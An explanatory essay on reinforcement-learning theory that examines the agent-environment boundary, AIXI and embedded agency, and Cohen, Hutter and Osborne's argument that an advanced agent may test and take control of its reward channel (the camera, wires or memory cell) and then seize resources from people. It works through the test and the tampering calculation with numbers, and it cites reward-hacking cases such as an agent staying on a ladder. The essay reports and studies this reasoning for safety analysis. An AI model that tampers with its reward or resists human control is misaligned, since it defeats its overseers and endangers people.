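# Distal and proximal models of reward, and the assumed boundary between an agent and its environment

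## How the standard model separates an agent from its environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from a numerical score called the reward. The designers arrange for the reward to go up when the agent does what they want, and the agent tries to get as much of it as possible. Some machinery always sits between what people want and the number the agent receives, such as a judge who types in a score, a camera, a cable or a cell of computer memory. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent may come to treat the arrival of the signal as what earns reward (a proximal model), whereas its designers meant the state of the world behind the signal (a distal model). Such an agent would have a reason to take over the machinery.

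The argument relies on a mathematical model that puts the agent on one side of a boundary and everything else, including the machinery that provides reward, on the other. An actual AI system is a computer in a building, so whether the argument holds for it depends on what the boundary consists of.

### The loop of actions and percepts

The field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), calls the learner and decision maker the agent and everything outside it the environment. At each discrete time step, the agent picks an action and then receives an observation and a reward from the environment. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The robot can search for cans or wait for somebody to bring one, and when its battery is low it can also go and recharge. It gets a reward of 1 for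 each can and −3 if its battery runs out and a person has to rescue it. The robot aims to maximize its total reward over the long run, so one that has learned well may pass up a can now to avoid a flat battery later.

A percept consists of an observation and a reward. If $a_t$ is the action at step $t$ and $e_t = o_t r_t$ is the percept that follows it, the history is the sequence $a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \dots$ of everything that has passed between agent and environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general form of the theory, in which what comes next may depend on the whole history. The agent is a policy, a function from histories to actions (or to probabilities of actions). The environment is a function that takes a history and an action and returns a probability for each possible next percept.

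### World models and how the agent weighs them

An agent that does not know its environment can keep a collection of candidate environments, or world models, and a weight for each. The weights before any experience are the prior. After each percept the agent revises them by Bayes' rule:

$$w_{\text{new}}(\nu) = w_{\text{old}}(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(e_t \mid \text{history}, a_t)}{\xi(e_t \mid \text{history}, a_t)}$$

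Here $\nu$ is one world model, $\nu(e_t \mid \dots)$ is the probability it gave to the percept that arrived, and $\xi$ is the average of that probability over all the models, weighted by the old weights. A model gains weight if it gave the percept a higher probability than this average.

Suppose the can-collecting robot has two models of the office, each with weight ½. Waiting by the kitchen brings a can with probability 0.9 under the first model and 0.3 under the second, so the weighted average probability is 0.6. If the robot waits and a can arrives, the first model's weight rises to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.75, and a second can raises it to 0.9. If both models had given the same probability to every can, the weights would have stayed at ½ however many cans arrived. Experience changes the models' relative weights only where their predictions differ, and until then the weights are those set by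 the prior.

If the true environment is among the candidates and has a positive weight, the predictions of an agent that learns this way converge on the true probabilities with probability one. This follows from a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, which Meulemans and colleagues restate for agents. The guarantee covers only the future that the agent's own policy will produce, not what would have followed from actions the agent never takes.

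### AIXI

In 2000 Marcus Hutter combined Bayesian updating with planning and let the collection of world models include every environment that a computer could simulate. He called the resulting agent AIXI. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits its simplest version into one line, which is easier to follow in two steps. The first step gives a weight, $W$, to every sequence of percepts that might follow from a sequence of actions:

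$$W(e_1\dots e_m \mid a_1\dots a_m) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\dots a_m)\,=\,e_1\dots e_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Each computer program $q$ is one candidate environment. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. When it runs $q$ on a list of actions, it outputs a list of percepts. The sum includes only the programs whose output matches the percepts in question. A program of length $\ell(q)$ bits has prior weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, and $W$ is the total weight of the included programs. A ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1024, and a twenty-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. Each extra bit halves the weight, which is a numerical form of Occam's preference for simple explanations.

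The second step is planning, and it gives the action rule:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\;\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\dots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,[r_k+\dots+r_m]\;W(e_1\dots e_m \mid a_1\dots a_m)$$

The current step is $k$ and the agent's last step is $m$, so the square bracket contains the total reward still to come. Each $\sum$ averages over the possible percepts at a step, and each $\max$ picks the best action at a step. They alternate because the agent sees the percept at step $k$ before it chooses an action at step $k+1$. The outermost $\arg\max$ returns the best action rather than its value.

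The agent learns by eliminating programs that would have printed percepts other than the ones it received before step $k$. Those programs drop out of the sum that defines $W$. This is Bayes' rule for models that give each percept a probability of one or zero. Hutter notes that random environments need no separate treatment because they are mixtures of deterministic ones.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent gets a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by this prior. It does not get the highest possible reward in every environment. No program can compute its choices exactly, so nobody can build it, but Hutter reports that an approximation learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simple form of poker without prior knowledge of the rules. Theorists use AIXI as a limiting case. Because its memory and computing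 time are unrestricted, anything it cannot represent must be due to the form of the equation.

### Three assumptions in one boundary

The word "boundary" covers three assumptions about AIXI that can come apart.

The *fixed interface* is the assumption that what counts as an action, an observation and a reward is settled in advance. The symbols $a$, $e$ and $r$ in the equation express this assumption. Hutter fixes a finite set of actions and a finite set of percepts before the agent starts. Every maximum is taken over the actions and every sum over the percepts, and each program $q$ must read actions and print percepts from these sets. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) similarly describes two entities that affect each other only through a defined communication interface. Under this assumption, AIXI always knows whether it received a reward of 1, though it may be very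 unsure why.

The *protected policy* is the assumption that nothing in the environment can alter the agent's memory or its decision rule. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe AIXI as a Cartesian dualist because its actions respond to percepts but no event in the environment overwrites the policy that produces them. The past terms of the equation contain part of this assumption, since they take the actions and percepts up to step $k-1$ to be the true record, not a stored copy that might decay. The later maxima, from $\max_{a_{k+1}}$ to $\max_{a_m}$, contain the rest. AIXI plans as though the same chooser will maximise the same sum at every later step, and the equation has no term for a step at which someone has damaged or retrained the agent. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential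 Decision Theory*, point out that an environment which contains the agent might modify the agent's algorithm, so that it takes different actions from the ones it planned.

The *agent outside its own model* is the assumption that the hypotheses describe the environment but not the agent. The expression $U(q, a_1 \dots a_m)$ builds this in by taking actions as free inputs and outputting only percepts. Since no program $q$ predicts actions, the history never counts as evidence for or against a theory of where actions come from. Even if the programs did predict actions, none could contain an exact copy of AIXI, because no program computes AIXI. In Wyeth and Hutter's terms, AIXI belongs to a harder level of incomputability than the environments it considers.

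A model can give up one of these and keep the others. For example, the agents that Meulemans and colleagues study predict their own actions as well as their percepts, but actions and percepts still alternate, so the interface stays fixed.

None of the three stops AIXI from modelling the wires and sensors that lead up to its reward. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI as its brain. Its observations are camera images and sound, its actions drive the motors and the loudspeaker, and its reward combines a measure of the robot's condition, such as battery level, with a score from a teacher. A program $q$ that predicts such rewards may well describe the teacher, the button the teacher presses, and the radio link to the robot. It may also describe what would happen to the reward if the robot's arm pulled out the receiver and wired in a substitute. All of this belongs to the environment, up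 to the $r_k$ that the program prints. Hutter lists manipulating or threatening the teacher among the behaviours that need study before anyone releases such a robot. He also asks whether it would hack its own reward system, and guesses that it probably would not, because the long-term result would be death and little reward.

AIXI cannot model its own computation. It can consider the possibility that its actions will stop having any effect, because some program $q$ will print a reward of zero at every step after an anvil lands on the robot's head, whatever actions come in. But no $q$ can express the possibility that the anvil changes how AIXI chooses its actions. *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue about this difficulty, explains that AIXI could learn to predict the readings of a sensor aimed at the cells that store its memories and still have no hypothesis under which its future behaviour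 depends on those cells.

### Where the textbooks draw the line

Ordinary reinforcement learning draws the boundary less explicitly and less strictly than the theory of AIXI. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the general rule that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. This usually places the boundary well inside the body of a robot or person, so a robot's motors, linkages and sensors count as environment, as do a person's muscles and skeleton. The boundary marks "the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge", so an agent may know exactly how its environment works and still find the task hard, as people do with a Rubik's cube.

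Sutton and Barto also count reward as external to the agent in every case, although they presume that it is computed inside the body of an animal or a robot. Their reason is that the reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it arbitrarily.

That "must" is a requirement on whoever sets up the problem, and it does not physically protect the hardware that computes the reward. The can-collecting robot cannot change the office door arbitrarily either, but it can still push it open. If the reward computation is also part of the environment, the robot's actions can affect it too, provided the robot can physically reach the hardware. The textbook convention therefore allows the kind of intervention that worries Cohen and colleagues.

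There is also no single correct place for the boundary. Sutton and Barto allow several agents in one robot, each with its own boundary, where one agent's high-level decisions form part of the situation that a lower-level agent faces. In an exercise in the chapter, students consider whether there is any fundamental reason to define a driver's actions as movements of the pedals and wheel, the torque of the tyres on the road, muscle twitches, or choices of where to go. The choice of boundary has mathematical consequences. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers a pre-processing step that one researcher treats as part of the agent and another as part of the environment. The problem is the same, but the value functions (the estimates of future reward that many algorithms rely on) differ, and a standard analysis may give different performance guarantees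 for the two versions.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues that the field has no theory of what lies on the agent's side of the boundary. It attributes this to an "environment spotlight", a habit of modelling environments in detail and treating the agent as little more than the means of producing a solution. The standard mathematical model of an environment is the Markov decision process, in which the next situation and reward depend only on the present situation and action. According to the paper, there is no clear equivalent for agents, since a particular learning algorithm is only one example of what might go on inside one. The field's basic mathematical language therefore doesn't cover questions about the boundary or about agents that are part of their world. The criticism fits AIXI fairly well, because its world models can be as intricate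 as any program, while the theory represents its policy only as a function, with no parts that the world could damage.

### Dualistic and embedded agents

A *dualistic* agent is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses the term for the standard set-up and notes that it accurately describes a program that plays chess or Go, which helps explain why the set-up is so common. The description is often false for agents in the real world, because the environment contains them and carries out their computations. These agents are *embedded*, meaning that they are made of parts of the world they model and can be changed by it.

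*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the best-known account of the difference, using two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees it only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence, and her situation differs from his in four ways. She has no well-defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about and improve herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. Demski and Garrabrant use AIXI as the formal model of Alexei.

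Without these channels, Emmy has no fixed interface with her environment. Because she is made of ordinary parts, her policy is not protected, and because she reasons about herself, she must include herself in her model. Less obviously, these differences also complicate choice. AIXI's $\arg\max$ needs a function that gives an outcome for every possible action. Emmy has no such function readily available, because her action is one more fact about the world she is modelling. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent must choose between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill. If it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the ten, then taking the five has probability zero, and the expected value of taking the five, calculated as usual by conditioning on the action, is zero divided by zero.

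Emmy's size causes a different problem. A Bayesian learner starts with a set of complete hypotheses and rules out the ones that fail. Emmy's head is too small to hold even one complete and accurate description of a world that includes her, so the truth is not among her hypotheses. The convergence theorem does not apply to her because it assumes that the truth is among them.

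## Two models of reward and the test that separates them

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne begin with a thought experiment that removes the difficulty of measuring what people want. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures, without error, how good the world is. The designers point a camera at the box, a character-recognition program reads the image, and the computer passes the number to a reinforcement learner as its reward. The agent starts with no model of the world, so it has to learn how its actions affect the number. Cohen and Hutter summarise what they expect to happen in a short article for The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. Cohen explains the argument at length in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

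### Two hypotheses that fit the same record

After running for a while, the agent has a record of past rewards, each of which matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. On the distal model, the next reward will equal the number the box displays, while on the proximal model, it will equal the number the camera sees. Cohen took the terms from the problem of distal content, a puzzle in the philosophy of mind about how a perception can be about an object in the world rather than the image it casts on the retina. Other hypotheses put the source of reward even closer to the agent, at a wire or in a memory cell, but these two are enough for the argument.

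An earlier version of the ambiguity appears in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019), where a human operator rewards the agent by typing in a score. One world model predicts the reward the operator gives, and another predicts the reward the computer has stored. If nobody has tampered with the computer's memory, both models can be almost perfectly accurate about everything the agent has experienced.

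The 2019 paper also defines what makes a world model a model of one quantity and not another. A real-world feature $F$ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to states of the world. A world model $\nu$ models $F$ if its predicted rewards have the same probabilities as the values that $F$ would really take, whatever the agent does:

$$P_\nu(r_t = x \mid a_1\dots a_t) = P_{\text{world}}(F_t = x \mid a_1\dots a_t)\quad\text{for every sequence of actions}$$

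If this holds, an agent that maximises reward according to $\nu$ is maximising $F$ in the real world. In the box example, the two features are the number on the display and the number in the camera's image. These numbers have matched for every action the agent has taken so far. The models differ because the definition also covers actions the agent has not yet tried, such as blocking the camera's view.

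### Six assumptions

An agent could have both hypotheses available and never do anything about them. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen gives six assumptions that lead from the ambiguity to a catastrophe:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would. Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty rounds of each. To do well, it has to work out in the first few rounds what earns points.
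2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty, which includes paying for information when the information is worth more than it costs.
3. The agent does not start out regarding the distal model as vastly more probable than the proximal one.
4. An experiment that separates the two models costs little.
5. If the agent has a rich enough range of actions, some plan would probably give it control of the world, and a sufficiently advanced agent would probably find the plan.
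6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a weaker opponent in any game that it is possible to win. The game here is a contest for energy, which the agent would use to protect its reward and people would use to grow food.

The first four assumptions lead the agent to run the experiment and adopt the proximal model, and the last two explain why that would be dangerous. According to The Conversation, the agent would never stop trying to raise the probability that its camera will always register a 1, and it could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people. Whether taking control of the signal is the best plan depends on what else the agent can alter.

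Cohen does not think the second assumption has to hold, because he has designed an agent that violates it. But he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it unless somebody makes a special effort to prevent this. He repeats the warning in the abstract of a March 2026 talk, *The loss of control of AI* (Cohen, 2026), and lists pessimism, imitation of humans and short planning horizons as remedies. A pessimistic agent judges each plan by the worst result that any of its plausible world models predicts, so it tends to avoid anything as novel as interfering with its camera. Cohen adds that all these remedies seem to make a system less capable.

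### The sheet of paper

The agent can test which model is correct by putting a sheet of paper with a different number on it between the camera and the box. Suppose the box displays 0.8 and the paper shows 0.3. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.8 and the proximal model predicts 0.3. The designers connected the reward to the camera, so the agent receives 0.3.

Some illustrative numbers show how much the agent learns. Let it begin with a probability of 0.9 for the distal model and 0.1 for the proximal one. While the camera has a clear view, both models give each reward the same probability, so the odds stay at 9 to 1 after ten rewards or ten million. The test changes them. The proximal model gives the paper's number a probability of 1. The distal model might give it 0.01, to allow for the chance that the box switched to 0.3 while the agent could not see it. Bayes' rule then gives

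$$\frac{P(\text{proximal})}{P(\text{distal})}=\frac{0.1}{0.9}\times\frac{1}{0.01}\approx 11$$

The proximal model's probability has risen from 0.1 to about 0.92. A second test with the same result would raise it above 0.999.

The agent must also decide whether the test is worth running. Suppose it has 1,000 steps left. Honest work to improve the world gives a reward of 0.8 per step under either model, because the camera still has a clear view. Taking control of the camera and showing it a 1 gives a reward of 1 per step if the proximal model is right. If the distal model is right, the reward is only what the box displays while the agent neglects its work, say 0.5. With starting probabilities of 0.1 for the proximal model and 0.9 for the distal model, controlling the camera yields an expected 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 per step. An agent that cannot run the test therefore does honest work and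 earns a total reward of 800.

An agent that knows which model is right can do better by doing honest work in one case and taking the camera in the other, for an expected total of 0.9 × 800 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 820. Knowing the answer is worth 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 20, while the test gives up at most one step's reward. The figure of 20 assumes that the test is infallible. If there is a 0.01 chance that the distal model is right and the reward matches the paper anyway, the figure falls to about 17.

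If $p$ is the starting probability of the proximal model and $N$ is the number of steps left, the answer is worth $0.2\,p\,N$. A test that gives up a full reward of 1 is worth running when $p$ is greater than $5/N$. That threshold is 1 in 200 for an agent with 1,000 steps left and 1 in 200,000 for an agent with a million. The proximal model can therefore be far less plausible than the distal one and still be worth testing, provided that the agent plans far enough ahead. With five steps left, the test in this example is never worth running, however plausible the proximal model is. Cohen's own example of a test not worth running has odds of a billion to one and only five rewards to come, and he accepts that his conclusion would not apply to a sufficiently short-sighted agent.

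Some agents might not need to run the test. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper to which Cohen contributed, compares the agent to a bear cub that a trainer rewards with fish, and that can simply take the fish once it is grown. An AI that never interfered with its reward during training might later work out how the reward reached it, and reinterpret its past successes as cases in which a memory location received a high value. An agent that understands cameras would also know that a covered lens cannot transmit the number on the box. Such an agent would start by giving the distal model a probability far below 0.9. In the example above, once the proximal model's probability exceeds 0.6, taking the camera has a higher expected value than honest work, even without a test.

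### When the proximal model starts too far behind

Cohen thinks the third assumption fails for a program that only plays chess. Its distal model is simply that reward comes from winning at chess. The proximal model has to include a planet, a computer on that planet that simulates a game of chess, and a physical process in the computer that registers a win. This is so much more complicated that a rational agent would spend no time on it. The fourth assumption is also doubtful, since it is hard to see how the program could arrange an experiment by moving chess pieces.

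AIXI's prior gives a rough sense of scale, since it halves a program's weight for each extra bit. If the proximal model needs 100 more bits than the distal one, its starting probability is about one in 10³⁰, and the test in the example would be worthwhile only for an agent with more than 6 × 10³⁰ steps left. With ten more bits, about 5,000 steps are enough. An agent that runs errands in the real world already needs a detailed model of computers and cameras, so Cohen expects the proximal model to need few extra bits. The argument therefore applies to general agents but not to narrow ones, though the line between the two depends on description lengths that nobody has measured.

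One of the interviewers suggested that the trainers could hold paper in front of the camera themselves a few times and tell the agent that these rewards do not count. Cohen replied by imagining a button that marks a reward as not real. A slightly longer proximal model still fits this training, one in which reward equals the number the camera sees unless somebody has pressed the button. While the button is down, the agent receives no reward that counts, so nothing the model predicts for those moments can be wrong, and the experiment cannot separate it from the distal model.

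The button makes the proximal model longer and leaves the distal model unchanged. If the extra clause adds ten bits, the starting odds in the example rise from 9:1 to about 9,000:1, and the test is no longer worthwhile for an agent with 1,000 steps left. The agent would need about 46,000 steps left for the test to be worthwhile. Cohen said that such moves might add up to a bias strong enough to keep an agent from considering the proximal model, and that he would like people to study them.

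His 2019 paper with Vellambi and Hutter builds such a bias into the prior. The agent, called BoMAI, works in a sealed room with its operator and tries to maximize only the rewards in the current episode, which ends before the door opens. The authors worry that it might adopt a model in which its reward is whatever a certain memory cell holds, and trick the operator into having someone alter the cell later. To discourage this, the prior multiplies a model's weight by $\beta$, a number less than 1, once for each cell of working memory the model uses to predict events within an episode. A model that tracks the effects of the agent's actions on the outside world should need more cells than one that tracks only the room.

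Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter prove that, as $\beta$ approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI eventually plans only with models in which it cannot raise its current rewards through the outside world. The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate model without this property uses more memory than the true model. They support this assumption with a survey of game-playing programs on a public leaderboard, in which the better performers used more memory in larger environments. The survey supports the general idea that larger systems take more memory to model, but it is weak evidence about the two hypotheses at issue here, which may differ by a single clause about a memory cell.

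### Where the argument uses the boundary

The distal and proximal models differ on what causes the reward, but not on its value. Because the interface is fixed, an agent that receives 0.3 is certain that it received 0.3. The calculation depends on this fixed interface, since the likelihoods of 1 and 0.01 must be probabilities of the same event. When an interviewer asked Cohen where the reward was coming from, he answered that the number on the paper would reach the agent in a form that its algorithm treats as reward. The program's inputs therefore determine which model is correct.

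The argument also requires that the agent can affect the camera and the computer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* contrasts this with reinforcement learning theory, which it describes as placing the reward mechanism outside the agent's environment, so that actions can change only the mechanism's inputs. The box argument places the mechanism inside the environment, as in Hutter's robot example, but still treats the number it delivers as beyond dispute.

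The boundary also matters for the agent's memory. The test lasts one step, and the agent relies on its result in every later step. In the Conversation article, the agent remembers that its reward matched the camera and not the box. That memory is a physical record in a computer. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter state that their safety proof, like all results in computer science, assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer running the algorithm. Their agent can therefore consider that somebody might alter a stored reward in the future, but it cannot doubt the stored rewards it learned from.

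An agent that could doubt its records would learn less from the paper. If it allowed for corrupted records, and so gave a remembered match a probability of 0.06 under the distal model instead of 0.01, the same test would give the proximal model a probability of about 0.65 instead of 0.92. In the interview, a host asked whether an agent might edit its memory to forget its low rewards. Cohen replied that he could think of no world model under which this would maximise reward. His answer is right for an agent whose history is the true record by definition, as AIXI's is.

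The boundary also fixes what the agent is trying to maximise before it weighs any hypothesis. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, which uses the same framework as AIXI, defines the agent's goal as maximising the reward it receives through a dedicated channel, "so in a sense its goal is fixed". This definition leaves open which events in the world lead to reward.

The result of the test has another possible interpretation. Someone who wants a warm house and holds a match under the thermometer learns that thermometers respond to matches, not that they wanted a high reading all along. An agent could similarly hold that its goal is a high number on the box, that its reward is usually an accurate reading of that number, and that the paper made one reading wrong. This hypothesis predicts exactly the same rewards as the proximal model, with or without the paper, so no experiment on the camera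 could distinguish them.

The action rule, not the evidence, rules out that interpretation, because it adds up the rewards that the agent receives and has no term for what those rewards were supposed to measure. At one point in the interview, Cohen describes reward as an observation that the algorithm takes as evidence about its goal. Taken literally, this would mean the agent could dismiss the covered camera as a faulty instrument, since evidence can mislead. His conclusion requires received reward to be the goal itself. Covering the camera with the paper then refutes the distal model, because that model makes a false prediction about received reward.

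### Means and ends in data about people

A similar ambiguity arises for systems that learn what people want by watching their choices. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it and eat them for her health, and her choice fits both explanations. In the first case, vegetables are a terminal goal, something she wants for itself, and a helpful assistant should cook more of them. In the second, they are an instrumental goal, a means to something else, and the assistant should look for healthier ice cream.

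The paper puts this in terms of reward and value. The reward $r$ of a state is what the person gets from being in it, and its value $V_*$ also counts what they can expect to follow. A learned reward function $\hat r$ conflates the two if, after rescaling and shifting, it is a mixture of both:

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*,\qquad c>0,\quad 0<\beta\le 1$$

Here $\beta$ is the degree of conflation, and has nothing to do with the memory penalty above.

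An example with three states shows how a small amount of conflation can do great damage. The agent usually spends a long time in a common state with reward 0, then passes through an instrumental state with reward −1 and reaches a terminal state with a large reward $M$ before returning to the common state. Suppose $M$ is 100 and the wait in the common state averages 100 steps. A full cycle then takes about 102 steps and earns 99, or 0.97 a step. Now suppose the learned reward function assigns 5 instead of −1 to the instrumental state. Under that function, staying there forever earns 5 a step, while completing the cycle earns only 105/102, or about 1.03. The agent therefore stays, and the person gets −1 at every step, which is the worst possible average.

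Marklund and colleagues prove that, in their example, any fixed degree of conflation has this effect if $M$ is large enough and visits to the terminal state are rare enough. They also show how a common training method produces conflation. The method learns from a person's choices between short clips of behaviour, and assumes that the person compares only the reward collected within each clip. But a person who looks ahead also considers what is likely to happen afterwards. If both clips consist of one step from the same starting state, the reward of that state cancels out, and the choice depends on the value of the states where the clips end. The method then records this value as reward.

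The theorems about severe misalignment cover only the three-state example, but the paper cites a comparable failure in experiments by Ibarz and colleagues (2018). In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward function gave a high score for going up the ladder, and the trained agent stayed on the top rung and never finished the level.

Better modelling can resolve this ambiguity. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes a model in which people's choices depend on both their expectations and the reward they have just seen, and shows that a system using it can infer a person's goals whatever the person believes. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) likewise argues that a learner needs to represent why people value an outcome, not only that they do. The assistant could also run a test by offering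 Alice an ice cream as healthy as the vegetables. The result could favour either interpretation, because Alice's preference does not depend on what the assistant records.

In the box example, the designers determined the result of the test when they connected the reward to the camera. A more accurate model of the box would not help, because the box is already accurate. Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" because it suggests that a more careful choice of reward would prevent the problem. The agent on the ladder would finish the level if its reward function were correct, but the agent with the camera has a correct reward function and, on Cohen's argument, still abandons the task.

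Cohen extends his argument to inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives no reward and infers a goal from recordings of what people do. On the distal model, people acted to bring about good things and avoid harm. On the proximal model, they acted to make the machine record human-like actions, which their behaviour also reliably did. An agent that adopted the proximal model would try to control the recordings. Cohen thinks an agent learning in this way would have a similar reason to test the two models, though he allows that it might find the proximal one implausible from the start.

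## What counts as the reward when the agent is part of the world

The number on the box passes through several more links after the camera. A character-recognition program turns the image into digits, a wire carries the digits into the computer, a memory cell stores them, and the agent's program reads the cell. Cohen told Hear This Idea that one could hypothesize that the source of reward is at any one of these links. He calls a model proximal because it puts the source nearer to the agent's computation. This description assumes that the computation has a particular location, which is hard to identify in a machine whose reward channel and decision-making run on the same kind of parts.

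### Following the signal inward

The sheet of paper separates the box from the camera, and similar tests separate the later links.

| Reward equals the number... | Test that separates this model from the one above |
|---|---|
| on the box | |
| in the camera's image | Hold a sheet of paper with another number in front of the lens |
| that the character-recognition program outputs | Show the camera a 3 drawn so that the program reads it as an 8 |
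| on the wire into the computer | Splice in a different signal after the program's output |
| in the memory cell | Have another program overwrite the cell |
| that the agent's program reads | Make the program read from a different cell |

In all five tests, an interruption changes what comes after it in the chain but not what comes before, so the reward always matches the links on the agent's side. An agent that ran every test would reject one model after another until only the model in the bottom row was left. If the agent never interrupts the channel, Cohen thinks the distal and proximal models are equally correct.

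The agent can have a reason to take the camera before it reaches the bottom row. Suppose it has ruled out the box and assigns a probability of 0.5 to the camera's image, 0.3 to the memory cell and 0.2 to the number its program reads. If it shows the camera a 1 and leaves the rest of the chain intact, it expects a reward of 1 per step, because all three models predict a 1. If it overwrites the memory cell instead, it is sure of a 1 only under the last two models, which have a combined probability of 0.5. Uncertainty about the inner links therefore gives the agent a reason to keep the wires behind the camera working, but no reason to leave the camera alone.

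Whether the series has a last member depends on the kind of agent. For AIXI it does, because each candidate program prints a reward and nothing lies between the printed number and the received one. In a computer, reading a memory cell takes several physical steps. The charge in the cell tips an amplifier, and the result goes to a fast temporary store and then to a register in the processor, where an arithmetic circuit can use it. Each step could have its own row in the table. The number of rows would be finite, because only so many components lie between the cell and the agent's next action, but no component marks the point where the machine stops delivering the reward and starts using it. After the signal reaches the register, it affects a sum, the sum affects a comparison, and the comparison affects the action.

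### Predicting the reward and identifying it

The sheet of paper helps determine which model predicts the reward that the agent receives, but not which physical event counts as receiving it.

Two engineers could have a perfect simulation of the agent's computer, agree about every voltage in it, and still disagree about what the reward is. Suppose one says it is the number in the memory cell, and the other says it is the number in the processor's register. They cut the connection between the cell and the register, then load 0.8 into the cell and 0.3 into the register. Both engineers predicted both numbers, so the experiment gives neither of them a reason to change their mind.

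The agent has a record of what it received, but the record alone can't show whether the reward is in the register or the cell. The record shows 0.3 because the register feeds it. If somebody rewired the machine so that the cell fed the record, the same experiment would record 0.8. The agent has learned which component supplies its record, and this identifies the reward only if whatever goes into the record counts as the reward.

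The test with the paper has the same limit, because it takes for granted which number the agent received. The fixed interface settles this by stipulation. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, relies on such a stipulation even though it models the agent's insides. Its formal model has separate sets for environment states, observations, actions and the agent's internal states, with three functions connecting them. It adds the internal states to the standard model, but it still labels every state from the start as part of the agent or the environment, which is the same kind of choice a programmer makes when naming a variable "reward".

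For an embedded agent, someone has to choose which physical facts count as the reward. The reward could be the content of a particular register or memory cell, whatever value the decision rule reads, or the input to an ideal function that the hardware approximates.

### A cell, a reading or the input to a function

If the reward is the number in one particular cell on one particular chip, the terms "distal" and "proximal" are well defined. The causal chain ends at the cell, and every model that places the source of reward earlier in the chain makes a testable prediction about what the cell will hold. Rewriting the cell changes the reward, by definition. But this definition gives odd results when data moves. Operating systems routinely move data between physical locations, so the agent's program may soon be reading a different cell while the old one holds unrelated data, which is now the agent's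 reward under this definition. If engineers transfer the agent to a new computer, its reward remains in the old one, even if the new computer has an exact copy of the cell.

It seems more natural to say that the reward is whatever value the decision rule reads. This is close to Cohen's answer, that the number counts as reward because the algorithm treats it that way. The definition still applies if the program uses a different memory cell or runs on a different computer. Rewriting a value changes the reward only if it happens before the program reads the value.

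On this definition, the distal and proximal models are distinct as long as there is one decision rule and it stays the same. Planning makes that condition hard to meet because AIXI adds up future rewards. To predict tomorrow's reading, an embedded version would have to know what will count as its decision rule tomorrow. Suppose somebody changes the rule overnight so that it reads a cell that always holds a 1. Tomorrow's reward will be 1 if it is defined as what the new rule reads, or whatever the original cell holds if it is defined as what the old rule would read. Everything the agent has received so far is consistent with both definitions.

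Copying the agent causes a similar problem. If one copy of the decision rule reads 1 and another reads 0, the original agent's reward might be 1, 0 or the average, and the definition does not settle which. Several processes can also end up reading the reward without anyone copying the agent. Demski and Garrabrant note that Emmy, their embedded agent, may start other optimisers as subroutines while working on a problem, sometimes unintentionally, and that their goals may conflict with hers. A definition that refers to "the" decision-maker then no longer identifies a single process.

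A mathematician might prefer to say that the computer approximates an ideal function, such as AIXI's action rule, and that the reward is one of the function's inputs. In the mathematics, the distinction between the distal and proximal models is exact, and Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter's 2019 definition of what a world model represents applies unchanged. Moving the agent to new hardware makes no difference, since both computers approximate the same function. Copying the agent causes a problem only when the copies receive different numbers, because the function then has two candidates for a single input.

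Relating the function to the machine is difficult because somebody has to supply a translation from voltages to inputs. Suppose an electrical fault changes the number in a register from 0.3 to 0.8. Under one translation, the function received 0.8 and the computer evaluated it correctly. Under another, the voltages are the same, but the function received 0.3 and the computer made an error. If the agent learns to cause such faults on purpose, it is earning reward under the first translation and damaging its own reasoning under the second.

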